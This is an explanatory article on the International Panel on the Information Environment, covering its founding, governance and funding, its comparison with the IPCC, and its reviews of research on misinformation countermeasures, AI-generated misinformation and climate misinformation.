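# The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE)

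## What the IPIE is and how it was founded

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) is an independent scientific organisation that assesses research on misinformation, artificial intelligence (AI) and the systems through which people get information. It is a non-profit legally domiciled in Zurich, Switzerland. Sheldon Himelfarb, who ran an American peacebuilding organisation, and Philip Howard, a professor at Oxford, founded it and launched it publicly in May 2023. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The IPIE writes for policymakers, industry and civil society, and studies threats including AI bias, algorithmic manipulation and disinformation.

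Much of the IPIE's output comes from Scientific Panels, temporary groups of researchers that each study one topic, typically for nine or twelve months. According to the IPIE's *Our Scientific Panels*, a panel can commission a Synthesis Report, which is a full report on a body of evidence for expert readers, or a Technical Report on a point of method or a narrow question. The IPIE also issues Summaries for Policymakers, which are short versions for governments. It does not fact-check individual stories or posts.

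### Basic terms

The information environment is the people, media, platforms and technologies through which people make, spread and receive information. The *Information Environment Project* at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defines it more broadly as the whole space in which people make sense of the world, "using tools from alphabets to artificial intelligence".

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a man who sells water filters makes up a notice that the town's tap water is contaminated and posts it online, he is spreading disinformation. A neighbour who believes the notice and forwards it unchanged to her family is spreading misinformation without meaning to deceive anyone. The information environment is everything that carries or responds to the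 notice, including the neighbours and their phones, the app that ranks the post, and the local paper that may print a correction.

Someone who sees the notice in a family chat usually cannot tell whether the sender believed it, so a single word for both cases is convenient. Some IPIE reports use "misinformation" to cover both. *What's stunning about the misinformation trend* (Himelfarb and Howard, 2021), an early CNN opinion article by the founders, also uses the word this way, treating disinformation as the more malicious and deliberate type of misinformation.

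A scientific assessment is an organised expert judgement of what existing research shows, how certain its findings are and where it has gaps. A new study might test whether a warning label on the tap-water notice makes readers doubt it, while an assessment would gather all the tests of warning labels, judge their quality and state how far they agree.

### The proposal of 2021

The idea became public on 28 April 2021, the third day of the first Nobel Prize Summit, which the Nobel Foundation and the US National Academy of Sciences organised. PeaceTech Lab, a non-profit that uses technology, media and data to prevent violence, hosted a ninety-minute session there titled "A Call for an Intergovernmental Panel on the Information Environment". Himelfarb, the Lab's president, moderated. The five speakers were Howard, then director of the Oxford Internet Institute; the internet pioneer Vint Cerf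 of Google; the economist Ian Goldin; the Nobel peace laureate Tawakkol Karman; and Katherine Maher of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

Later accounts usually credit the proposal to both founders, who described it as joint work themselves a year afterwards. The records from 2021 suggest it came more from Himelfarb's side. The National Academies' *Solution Sessions Agenda* attributes it to the "leadership at PeaceTech Lab", and PeaceTech Lab (2021) wrote of having "spearheaded" the idea. Howard's recorded contribution to the session was to argue that engineering always has political consequences, and that an IPIE might be the place to start a sensible conversation about audits of algorithms. According to the summit's proceedings, the National Academies' *Our Future* (2021), the panellists agreed that the proposal was sound and worth pursuing. This is only mild support, because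 they were speaking at a session the proposer had organised.

Himelfarb and Howard made the fuller argument in the CNN article that October, writing that the volume and speed of misinformation were new. On a bad day, false claims about coronavirus from the Russian and Chinese governments could reach almost a billion social media accounts. They pointed to mobs in India, South Sudan, Myanmar and Mexico who had killed people over rumours on Facebook, Snapchat and WhatsApp, and to vaccine hesitancy during the pandemic. Yet nobody knew the extent of the problem, because researchers working alone got limited snapshots of data and the platforms often denied them access.

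They thought that teaching citizens to be more media literate was risky because it left individuals to withstand deliberate campaigns on their own. They considered it imprudent to let social media companies police themselves, because Facebook had known about harm to its users and had repeatedly failed to act. They instead proposed an international body "with government backing" that would bring together data scientists, psychologists, journalists and others to review existing studies and build a consensus on the scale of the problem. In time, it would help to set standards for a healthy information environment.

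This remedy only partly addresses the diagnosis, because a body that reviews published research is limited to the data the original researchers could get and cannot open a platform's records on its own. It can show what data is missing and press for access, as the IPIE (2023) did with its first reports, when its July 2023 press release called for "genuine scientific access to data from social media platforms".

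In the Boston Globe article *Global information wars are a threat to the planet*, founders Himelfarb and Howard (2022) initially called for a scientific initiative that would "monitor, verify, and inspect" what technology firms and government agencies do. At its launch, the IPIE announced a more limited mission that did not include inspection. It would provide independent assessments by "organizing, evaluating, and elevating research".

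### From a call to an organisation

Between October 2021 and March 2022, the first word of the proposed panel's name changed from "Intergovernmental" to "International". In March 2022, Howard, Karman and Maher joined the Cambridge researcher Gina Neff for a discussion at the SXSW festival in Austin, Texas. CRASSH (2022), a humanities and social science research centre at Cambridge, advertised the discussion as a call for a "strong, independent, and credible" International Panel on the Information Environment. The Boston Globe article of July 2022 likewise proposed a neutral, independent scientific body, and the description no longer included government backing. The founders did want researchers from Russia and China to take part, because they thought little would change "unless the worst offenders are at the table".

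Two meetings turned the proposal into an organisation. In September 2022, a chartering group of thirty experts from the social, behavioural and computer sciences met at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. They drafted a mission statement, a structure and a procedure for reaching scientific consensus. The leaders of the first research groups then met other experts at the UN University for Peace in Costa Rica to set the research agenda for the following months. The IPIE dates this meeting to January 2023 in its history of the launch, but some accounts place it in February.

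The IPIE launched at the second Nobel Prize Summit, "Truth, Trust and Hope", in Washington from 24 to 26 May 2023. Himelfarb and Howard presented the organisation from the main stage, and its researchers previewed the results of their first review of published studies at a smaller session. The IPIE then had a network of just over 200 scientists from 55 countries. The National Academies' *Nobel Prize Summit Fuels Initiatives to Combat Misinformation and Disinformation* (2023) gives the same numbers, but they come from Himelfarb's remarks at the summit and are not a separate count.

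The IPIE was proposed in April 2021 and launched publicly in May 2023, and it began publishing reports that July. Some reference works say it was established in December 2023, but that date most likely refers to its registration as a charitable entity in the Canton of Zurich, which took place in 2023.

### The founders and the "existential threat"

Howard, who brought the research background, studies how digital media affect political life. He is best known for his work on computational propaganda, the use of automated accounts and algorithms to manipulate public opinion online. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Philip Howard* lists *Computational Propaganda* among his ten books. According to Howard's website, his research funders have included the European Research Council, the US National Science Foundation, a research group at the chipmaker Intel and the United States Institute of Peace.

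Himelfarb joined the Institute of Peace in 2008 and in 2014 created PeaceTech Lab, which he spun out of the Institute as an independent organisation, according to the Nobel Prize's speaker profile, *Sheldon Himelfarb*. Earlier, he made documentaries, commented for National Public Radio and advised a member of the US Senate's foreign relations committee.

Howard and Himelfarb have changed titles since the launch, when Howard was Chair of the IPIE and Himelfarb was executive director of its Secretariat, the permanent staff. By late 2024 the IPIE's *Board of Trustees* listed Himelfarb as "Co-founder and Chair of the IPIE", while Howard had been listed that year as chief executive. "Chair of the IPIE" can thus mean either man, depending on the date of the document. Howard now leads the organisation as President, according to the IPIE's *Philip Howard*. Himelfarb, who has retired from PeaceTech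 Lab, chairs the trustees, as the Cooperative for Humanity's *Sheldon Himelfarb* (2026) confirms. Sebastián Valenzuela of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who presented findings at the launch, is Chief Science Officer.

At the launch, the founders announced that the organisation would address the "existential threats" of algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness in what automated systems show or decide), manipulation and misinformation. Himelfarb said in the IPIE's launch release (2023) that manipulation of the information environment was costing "billions of dollars and millions of lives". The release contains no source for either figure.

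The claim that misinformation is an existential threat came from the founders, not from an IPIE assessment. PeaceTech Lab was already describing false information this way in April 2021, two years before the IPIE published anything. The reasoning is indirect. The CNN article calls misinformation "the global problem that prevents other global problems from being solved". The argument is that people who believe false things about vaccines or the climate do not act on a pandemic or on warming, so misinformation is as serious as the dangers that go unaddressed because of it. This holds only if misinformation greatly changes what people and governments do. Examples of mob violence and vaccine refusal show that it can do harm in particular places, but they do not establish a threat to the survival of whole societies. It is also a little awkward that an assessment body announced the size of the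 problem before assessing it.

### Size and Scientific Panels

In 2026 the IPIE announced that its network had passed 500 affiliates, and its members come from 75 countries. An affiliate is a researcher whom the IPIE has admitted to its network and may ask to advise, review a report or join a Scientific Panel. The total is therefore a count of available experts and a poor guide to how many people work on a given report. Since the launch, the network has grown to about two and a half times its original size and the number of countries has risen by roughly a third, so the average number of affiliates per country has increased from fewer than four to nearly seven.

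The IPIE has set up Scientific Panels on six topics, which appear in the site menu above the IPIE's *Announcements*:

- standards for AI audits, meaning checks on an AI system's algorithms, data and uses
- climate science and information integrity, the UN's term for the accuracy, consistency and reliability of the information people can reach
- child protection and social media
- AI and peacebuilding
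- indexing the information environment
- AI and economic inclusion

The first group, on AI audits, was formed in 2024 and took up the subject Howard had raised at the summit three years earlier. The IPIE announced the groups on climate science, child protection and peacebuilding together at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. These topics only partly follow the founders' plan. In 2022 Himelfarb and Howard had proposed to begin with climate change, public health, humanitarian assistance and economic development. Climate change has its own Scientific Panel, and the work on peacebuilding and economic inclusion is close to humanitarian assistance and economic development. Public health has no panel, although Himelfarb and Howard had opened their case with it in 2021.

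## How closely the IPIE follows the IPCC's model

The IPIE borrowed from the IPCC the idea of a permanent body that weighs existing research on one subject and reports to policymakers. It left out the member governments, which commission the IPCC's reports and approve their summaries.

### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC has 195 member governments. It reviews published literature and does no research of its own, as Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water explains in *About IPCC*. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau, which is the IPCC's elected scientific leadership, nominate these experts. The member governments then decide in plenary whether the report should go ahead and, if so, agree its scope, schedule and budget.

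The same three groups propose the authors. In Britain, a national Focal Point puts forward the country's experts, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*. Governments can nominate authors, but the Bureau makes the final selection and looks for a range of disciplines and regions.

IPCC authors write a first draft, and anyone with relevant expertise can register to comment on it. The authors revise the draft, add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, and send the two documents to experts and governments together for comment. Governments then comment once more on the final version of the summary. Each chapter has at least two Review Editors, who check that the authors take every comment into account. When the report comes out, the IPCC also publishes the earlier drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments,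 about 14,000 of them in the last round, which is for governments only (IPCC, 2024).

Finally, governments endorse the text, scrutinizing some parts more closely than others. They approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in a session with the scientists who drafted it. They accept the long underlying report as a whole, without negotiating its wording. The IPCC uses the term "Synthesis Report" for the volume that combines the other reports of a cycle, and governments adopt its main text section by section.

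The scientists attend the approval session to make sure that any change is consistent with the underlying report, according to a second IPCC factsheet (2024). Governments can therefore weaken or remove a sentence more easily than they can insert a false one. During talks on the summary of the latest Synthesis Report, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

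Government control also takes time. An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six to seven years, and the current one has stalled over its timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on when the next reports should appear. The US withdrawal had already put the budget under significant pressure by March, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). At a resumed online session in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but again put off a decision on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

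### The same steps at the IPIE

No government has to request an IPIE report or agree to its outline. The IPIE's standing Science and Methodology Committee sets up a Scientific Panel for each topic, according to the IPIE's *Science and Methodology Committee*. In 2026, for example, the IPIE appointed Melissa Aronczyk to chair a new Scientific Panel on Information Integrity and the Climate Transition, whose planned subjects include the money behind climate misinformation.

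Academic researchers apply to become affiliates by filling in a form, and they can nominate colleagues when they register. In *Join Us*, the IPIE says it hopes everyone who wants to join will be able to. An affiliate is therefore closer to a registered reviewer at the IPCC than to an IPCC author. The IPIE is more selective later, when it invites some affiliates to join a Scientific Panel. A Membership Committee advises on these appointments, according to the IPIE's *Membership Committee*, but its mandate does not specify who makes the final choice.

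According to the IPIE's *Scientific Panels*, members of a panel work towards consensus through online consultations, meetings in person and "asynchronous peer review", in which reviewers comment in their own time. The Science and Methodology Committee's mandate promises "appropriate levels of peer review and endorsement" for each type of output, but it does not define those levels or specify who signs off a report. Neither description commits the IPIE to publishing reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. The IPCC publishes both, so an outsider can look up an objection and see why the authors rejected it.

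| | IPCC | IPIE |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Member governments agree the scope and outline | The Science and Methodology Committee sets up a Scientific Panel |
| Experts | Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau nominate; the Bureau selects | Researchers register as affiliates; the Membership Committee advises on appointments |
| Review | Experts, then experts and governments together, then governments alone | Peer reviewers, at a level that depends on the type of output |
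| Sign-off | Governments approve the summary line by line | The IPIE endorses its own reports; governments have no vote |
| Usual duration | Six to seven years for a cycle | Nine or twelve months for a Scientific Panel |
| New data | None | Original studies, surveys and indexes |

As the last row of the table shows, the IPIE departs from the IPCC's model by commissioning original studies. One of its Scientific Panels is also developing measures of how reliable information sources and platforms are, according to the IPIE's *Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment*. Individual IPCC authors publish research too, but the IPCC itself has no data of its own to defend. The IPIE is judging evidence it produced when it uses its own survey or index in an assessment.

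The IPIE also goes further towards giving advice than the IPCC does. The IPCC keeps its Synthesis Reports to questions that are "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The IPIE's committee recommends options for reducing harm and is responsible for having its findings "understood and acted upon", although the IPIE rules out direct lobbying and work with political campaigns.

### Governance and money

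A Board of Trustees governs the IPIE. It adopts the strategy and ensures that the organisation complies with the law, according to the IPIE's *Board and Management*. Himelfarb chairs the board, which oversees his co-founder Howard, the IPIE's President. The IPIE has listed three other trustees: John Momoh of Nigeria, Howard Rosen of Switzerland and Anna Sjöström Douagi of Sweden.

Trustees serve three-year terms, according to the IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*. Afromedia's *Global scientists gear up to combat misinformation* describes standing committees on methodology, ethical conduct and the network of researchers. The chairs of these committees and of the Scientific Panels form an Executive Committee that meets monthly. The Secretariat supports all these groups and drafts budgets five years ahead for the trustees to approve.

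The IPIE relies on philanthropic gifts, research grants and in-kind support. Its transparency statement, last updated in October 2025, refers to the "three largest funders" but names four: Carnegie, Ford, Knight and Oak. It does not specify which Carnegie institution. The statement gives each funder's share of the total and the split between personnel and other costs, but no amounts, so readers cannot tell how large the budget is.

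Some of the missing figures are available elsewhere:

- The Sloan Foundation's *Balliol College in the University of Oxford* records $249,000 awarded in 2022, before the launch, for Howard to form the IPIE.
- The Ford Foundation approved $700,000 in general support for April 2024 to March 2027.
- The Knight Foundation gave $750,000 towards three years of work, including policy fellows, a summit in New York and the Scientific Panel on indexing, as the IPIE (2024) announced.
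- The Conrad N. Hilton Foundation gave $100,000 to bring more "Global Majority" scholars, meaning those from outside the Global North, into the research, according to another announcement by the IPIE (2024).

These four grants total just under $1.8 million over several years. The total excludes funding from Carnegie and Oak, so it is not the IPIE's whole income. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, has also made a grant, but the IPIE does not list the network among its four top funders or the nine partners named alongside them.

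PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the 2024 accounts under the Swiss standard for a limited statutory examination, which is a lighter check than a full audit. Neither kind of audit tests whether a funder influenced the choice of topics.

### The founders' argument

The case for an IPCC-style body without governments has three premises:

1. The IPCC gave governments an agreed body of facts about the climate.
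2. Experts can assess research on the information environment in the same way.
3. People will trust an assessment more if it comes from a body free of states and technology firms.

All three appear in the founders' early statements. The 2022 event notice from CRASSH proposed that the IPIE do what the IPCC had done "to make the environmental crisis a global issue". Himelfarb told Steven Lee Myers of the New York Times that people had to approach the information environment "in the same way scientists approached the environment". Himelfarb and Howard appealed to neutrality and independence in their Boston Globe article.

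The IPCC's record largely supports the first premise. *How to better study—and then improve—today's corrupted information environment* (Norton and Shapiro, 2024), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, credits the IPCC with firmly establishing that humans cause climate change. It also traces the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement to the panel's work.

But governments accepted those facts partly because they had taken part in agreeing on them. The IPCC says that government endorsement underpins the authority of its reports. *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on its author's observation of IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022, argues that governments' sense of ownership builds up before the final session as well as during it. A delegation that has argued over a sentence and then approved it cannot easily dismiss it at the next climate talks. The IPIE has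 no equivalent procedure, so the IPCC's success supports the IPIE's design less than the founders' comparison implies.

### Whether the research is ready

Norton and Shapiro support the idea of an international body and mention the IPIE by name, but they doubt that the evidence is sufficient yet. When the IPCC wrote its first report, between 1988 and 1990, it could draw on decades of standardised measurements, including records of atmospheric carbon dioxide, weather balloon readings and sixteen years of satellite images. Research on the information environment has almost no standardised measurements, and its theories do not fit together well.

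To show how uneven the field is, their team surveyed papers published from 2017 to 2021 in ten leading journals across the social and computer sciences and in six general science publications. Of these, 49 percent used only Twitter data, although Twitter had only 436 million monthly users in 2021. YouTube had 2.3 billion but attracted far less research. About 65 percent of the papers analysed only Western democracies, and 60 percent analysed only English-language data. Relative to population, there were nearly twenty times as many papers about the United States, the European Union and Oceania as about the rest of the world.

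This is a serious problem for a body with a global mandate. A review can combine a hundred studies of American Twitter users into a precise estimate, but however careful the review is, the estimate may not apply to Telegram users in Nigeria. The Hilton grant may bring in scholars who notice that studies are missing, but it does not by itself produce them.

Another difficulty is that researchers disagree about what counts as misinformation, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in standard units. Much of the relevant data also belongs to private companies. The IPIE's survey found that 72 percent of researchers see lack of access to platform data as the major barrier, a figure that the Association of Foreign Press Correspondents' *Global information environment at risk* repeats.

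Claire Wardle, a prominent misinformation researcher, has criticised her field for working in silos. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Clean Up Our Information Environments* agrees with Wardle but doubts that more holistic research will follow, because whole environments are hard to study. It describes a matrix that the psychologist William McGuire drew up more than fifty years ago, with every way of constructing and delivering a message on one side and every possible effect on the other. Researchers would have had to fill every cell to understand persuasion fully.

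One response is to put research before assessment. In *A CERN Model for Studying the Information Environment*, Wanless and Shapiro (2022) argue that the field needs an effort on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share the cost of large-scale research. On this view, the IPIE copied the wrong institution, because the field's greatest need is shared instruments and data.

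The IPIE can reasonably answer that an assessment can be useful even where the evidence is thin, provided that it reports the gaps and does not treat absence of evidence as a finding. The IPCC does something similar by attaching a level of confidence to each main statement. The IPIE's Scientific Panel on indexing also directly addresses the shortage of common measures. But a budget built from grants of a few hundred thousand dollars a year cannot pay for anything like CERN. The premise therefore holds for narrow questions that many comparable studies have addressed, but is doubtful for an overall judgment on the state of the global information environment.

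### Whether independence brings trust

The best argument for keeping governments out is that states are among the sources of disinformation. Researchers who study autocracies regard national governments and state-backed media as serious threats, according to the same Association of Foreign Press Correspondents article. If an assessment found that state broadcasters were a leading source of false claims about vaccines, the IPCC's rules would allow that finding into the summary only if the governments that own the broadcasters agreed to it. Those governments might object, as Saudi Arabia did to the line on fossil fuels.

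The IPIE's independence also means that nobody is obliged to consider its findings. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policymakers. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) similarly expect that support from member states would increase a report's publicity and its effect on policy.

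Their proposal also shows that there are options besides the IPCC's consensus rule and excluding governments entirely. Independent experts without ties to government or industry would write an annual report, and a council of forty states would approve it, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Changing the experts' wording would take the same majority. A single state could add a dissenting footnote but could not block a sentence. In the vaccine example, the broadcasters' owners could record their objection, but the finding would stay in the text.

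Relying on foundations also raises a question about the IPIE's independence. None of the funders or partners it names is a social media or AI company, which supports its claim to be free of the firms it studies. But funders favor particular subjects. Ford describes its grant as general support, but the grant's stated purpose includes work on "algorithmic audits", and the IPIE formed its Scientific Panel on AI audits in the year the grant began. Howard had raised audits in 2021, so this does not show that Ford chose the topic. The Knight grant was to help launch a panel on digital literacy, which is not among the six panels the IPIE later listed. There is no evidence that either funder altered a finding. Publishing the amount and conditions of each grant would make this easier to rule out.

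### Two bodies built differently

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026, met in person in Madrid in April, and planned to launch a preliminary report on 1 July. Its forty experts review existing research and report every year. Governments created the panel but, unlike at the IPCC, do not control its assessments. Developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and have more say over nominations, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence.

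The UN body thus has an official audience, which the IPIE lacks, and its reports do not need line-by-line approval. It is less clearly independent of industry. Oweke points out that four of its forty experts work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments left its rules of procedure vague because they could not agree on them. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides matters such as conflicts of interest and the approval of reports.

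The Observatory on Information and Democracy is closer to the IPIE in subject. Its parent organisation, the Forum on Information and Democracy (2025), set out to build "an IPCC equivalent" and links the Observatory to a partnership that 55 countries have endorsed. Experts drew up a feasibility study, which the Forum presented to the partner states in September 2022, according to the Observatory's *About us* page. Researchers then worked in three Research Assessment Panels. In January 2024 the Observatory (2024) issued a second open call for existing research, emphasising the Global South. Anyone could submit studies through a website, which partly addresses the narrowness of the literature that Norton and Shapiro describe.

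The IPIE calls itself "the only scientific body systematically organizing, evaluating, and elevating research" to improve the global information environment. That is hard to reconcile with the work of the Observatory on Information and Democracy, which periodically evaluates academic research on the same subject for states and the public. The larger difference between the two is political, as Christophe Deloire, who chaired the Forum until his death in 2024, wanted regular summits and "undertakings by governments" alongside the science, according to a brochure by the Observatory (2024). The partnership gives the Observatory a group of states to address, but those states have endorsed principles for a democratic information space, which does not commit them to accept any particular scientific finding.

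## What its reviews of published research found

The IPIE uses two main methods to assess other people's research. A systematic review surveys the literature using fixed rules for finding and selecting studies, so that another team could repeat the search and check the choices. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of separate studies into an average. If ten teams had each tested a warning label on the false tap-water notice, a systematic review would collect the ten papers and describe what they found, while a meta-analysis would calculate the label's average effect on readers' judgement and how far the ten results differed.

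### From 4,798 publications to 18

Each of the IPIE's first two reports used one method. *Countermeasures for Mitigating Digital Misinformation* (2023) was a systematic review. Researchers searched two academic databases for work on misinformation and social media from November 2006 to December 2022 and found 4,798 publications after removing duplicates. Five coders, four of them graduate students, read the titles and abstracts and kept 874 that were in English, dealt with digital platforms and used empirical evidence. To make the task manageable, the team then cut the set to 588 by dropping papers from before 2020 with eleven or fewer citations and any papers from after July 2022.

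Of these, 359 proposed at least one remedy. Four came up most often:

- corrective information, such as a water company posting its own test results
- information and media literacy, which means teaching people to recognise false claims
- content moderation, which means removing or demoting posts and suspending accounts
- content labels, such as a "disputed" tag on a post

Many papers gave advice too vague to test, such as promoting "a culture of humility". Only 18 percent of the 588 papers reported what effect a remedy had. A remedy's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how well it works, and the IPIE warned that the four solutions offered most often were "not necessarily the most tested".

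The meta-analysis, *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023), covers only labels and corrections. The IPIE justified this choice by calling them the most recommended remedies, but labels came fourth in its own count. The two reports also disagree about how many papers had tested each remedy:

| Remedy | Papers proposing it | Papers reporting an effect, first report | Papers reporting an effect, second report |
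|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective information | 129 | 41 | 17 |
| Media literacy | 97 | 22 | 22 |
| Content moderation | 67 | 17 | 27 |
| Content labels | 51 | 27 | 41 |

The last two columns contain the same four numbers in a different order, so at least one of them must be wrong. The first report's version is more likely to be correct, because it is the only one in which corrections and labels are the two most tested remedies.

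The better reason for the choice is that researchers can only average experiments that measure a similar outcome and report enough statistics. The IPIE accepted randomised trials and quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. The outcome it used was how accurate or believable people found information. Only 21 publications had usable results, and the IPIE rejected three for a high risk of bias. The remaining 18 contained 43 studies, 19 of labels and 24 of corrections.

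The IPIE found only four suitable studies of media literacy, and the results of three were compatible with no effect. The evidence supporting content moderation came largely from computer analysis of social media posts, which can show how a false claim spread but not whether readers believed it.

### What the pooled results mean

The average effect of a label was 0.72 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much individual answers typically differ from the average. Suppose readers rate the tap-water notice for believability from 1 to 7, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 1.5 points. An effect of 0.72 would lower the average rating by about 1.1 points, for example from 4.5 to 3.4. The average reader who saw the label would judge the notice more accurately than roughly three quarters of those who did not.

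The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 0.38 to 1.05, or from about 0.6 to 1.6 points on that scale. Results from single studies varied far more, from 0.09 to 2.88. The average was 0.35 for political misinformation and 0.22, about a third of a point, for labels that combined text with a warning sign. These smaller effects were also more consistent across studies, so a platform planning a label of this kind should expect an effect closer to them than to the overall average.

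Corrections had an average effect of 0.55, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.74. The results also varied widely between studies. Given the variation that the IPIE reports, the standard formula gives a range of about −0.4 to 1.5 for the effect of a correction in a new setting. A negative number means that the correction made people's judgement worse.

Both averages concern belief. Only two of the studies the IPIE found tested whether labels change people's plans to share misinformation, and their combined result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A label that lowers belief may not reduce sharing, since a neighbour who doubts the notice may still forward it just in case. The first report also cites a field experiment in which credibility labels on news sources did not significantly reduce how much low-quality news people read.

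The averages are probably too high because of how the IPIE handled incomplete statistics. When a paper reported only that a p-value was below a threshold, which usually means the result was significant, the IPIE assumed that the value equalled the threshold and kept the study. It dropped studies that reported only that the p-value was above a threshold, which usually means the result was not significant. This removed 33 studies, 23 of labels and 10 of corrections, and left 43. The IPIE's checks for missing studies were inconclusive, although one suggested that the figure for labels was an overestimate.

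The reports also group rumours, propaganda and deliberate disinformation together, without separating honest mistakes from organised deception, although they do separate health from political topics. A label might work well on a neighbour's error and badly against a campaign that posts a new version every day. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in the United States. People rated posts around the time they saw the label or correction, so their ratings reveal little about what they believed a month later.

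The IPIE concluded that there is "an emerging scientific consensus" that labels and corrections help people evaluate misinformation. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, at least for short-term belief, but not a precise estimate of its size. Eighteen papers are also a weak basis for claiming a consensus.

### Misinformation made by generative AI

Nearly all the research in the 2023 reports predates the wide use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. In 2026 the IPIE published a second meta-analysis, *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI*. It combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. All the studies were randomised trials that measured how accurate or credible people found false AI-made material, and whether a countermeasure changed those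 ratings.

Participants in more recent studies found AI-generated text more accurate and credible than participants in earlier studies did, but were more sceptical of images and video, including deepfakes. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, IPIE scientists Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) add that people now often find false AI text more believable than true information. They think policymakers have been right to worry about deepfakes, but conclude that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI.

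The trend does not fully support that conclusion, because studies from different years also differ in their topics and test material, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of format. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared formats directly in an experiment with 982 Americans. Text, AI-generated images and video were equally credible for false claims about the missing flight MH370, but format affected credibility for claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This suggests that the effect of format depends on the subject. Valenzuela and Herasimenka's opening example is a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, which a former French ambassador to Israel shared in March 2026.

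The age of the AI models also matters. Neither summary of the meta-analysis names the models that produced the test material, beyond a general reference to systems "like ChatGPT". The trials had to pass peer review before the IPIE could pool them in the first half of 2026, so they almost certainly used models from 2025 or earlier, and some probably used much older ones. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while generative AI changes within months.

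Because of the delay, the findings on text probably understate how persuasive AI is now. Most trials used fixed passages, and the two scientists point out that chatbots, which can respond to a reader's doubts, appear to be substantially more persuasive. The finding on images may come to overstate people's distrust. If people distrust AI images because they have learned to look for errors such as extra fingers, they will lose that defence once the images no longer contain such errors.

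The most reliable countermeasure was preventive information, which people receive before they see a false claim. It may be a short explanation of how AI generates content, a reminder that AI makes mistakes or a prompt to think about accuracy. These measures lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter to two thirds of a point on the seven-point scale used above. Valenzuela and Herasimenka expect a substantial effect across hundreds of millions of users, but that assumes results from controlled experiments last and carry over to a busy social media feed.

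Such warnings may also make people doubt everything. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed participants videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation. Afterwards they called more news false but were no better at telling true stories from false ones. A fall in the credibility of misinformation is therefore an improvement only if true stories do not lose credibility as well.

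Labels modestly reduced credibility on average, but the results varied so much that the IPIE advises against relying on labels alone. A badly designed label can have no effect or backfire. One difficulty is that an "AI-generated" label shows where a text came from, not whether it is true. In an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought an article was less accurate when it had such a label, though the label's other effects were limited. Labels could therefore also reduce readers' trust in accurate articles written with AI.

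As in 2023, the evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe.

### Misleading claims about climate science

In June 2025 the IPIE published a systematic review, *Information Integrity about Climate Science*. Its questions adapt a formula that the political scientist Harold Lasswell published in 1948: who says what, in which channel, to whom and with what effects. The IPIE added a sixth question about possible solutions.

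The team searched three databases and found 2,276 publications. It narrowed these to relevant, peer-reviewed work in English from 2015 onwards, then kept the 269 papers with the highest citation scores for their year. Another 31 on law and computer science brought the total to 300. Two assistants recorded each paper's findings on the six questions, and the IPIE combined the answers in prose. Because it calculated no averages, the review can describe the kinds of deception that researchers have documented but cannot estimate how common they are. The IPIE also did not measure how consistently the two assistants classified the papers.

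The review attributes misleading claims mainly to organisations with money or power at stake:

- Fossil fuel companies denied or played down climate science while presenting themselves as green. Other industries behaved similarly. In a study of 37 airlines' websites, 44 percent of the claims about carbon offsets were misleading.
- Governments and parties took part, among them the Russian state, the US Republican Party and right-wing populist parties in Europe.
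- Conservative think tanks, some with anonymous funding, supplied arguments against climate policy and attacked the integrity of climate scientists.

Their message has shifted from outright denial to doubts about whether solutions work, which Klaus Bruhn Jensen, chair of the Scientific Panel, described to Swissinfo as "strategic scepticism". One example is the false claim that renewable energy caused a large blackout in Spain. Social media spread such claims, but so do newspapers and television, especially when they give contrarians the same weight as climate scientists. The review also draws attention to company sustainability reports and official government documents, which receive less public scrutiny.

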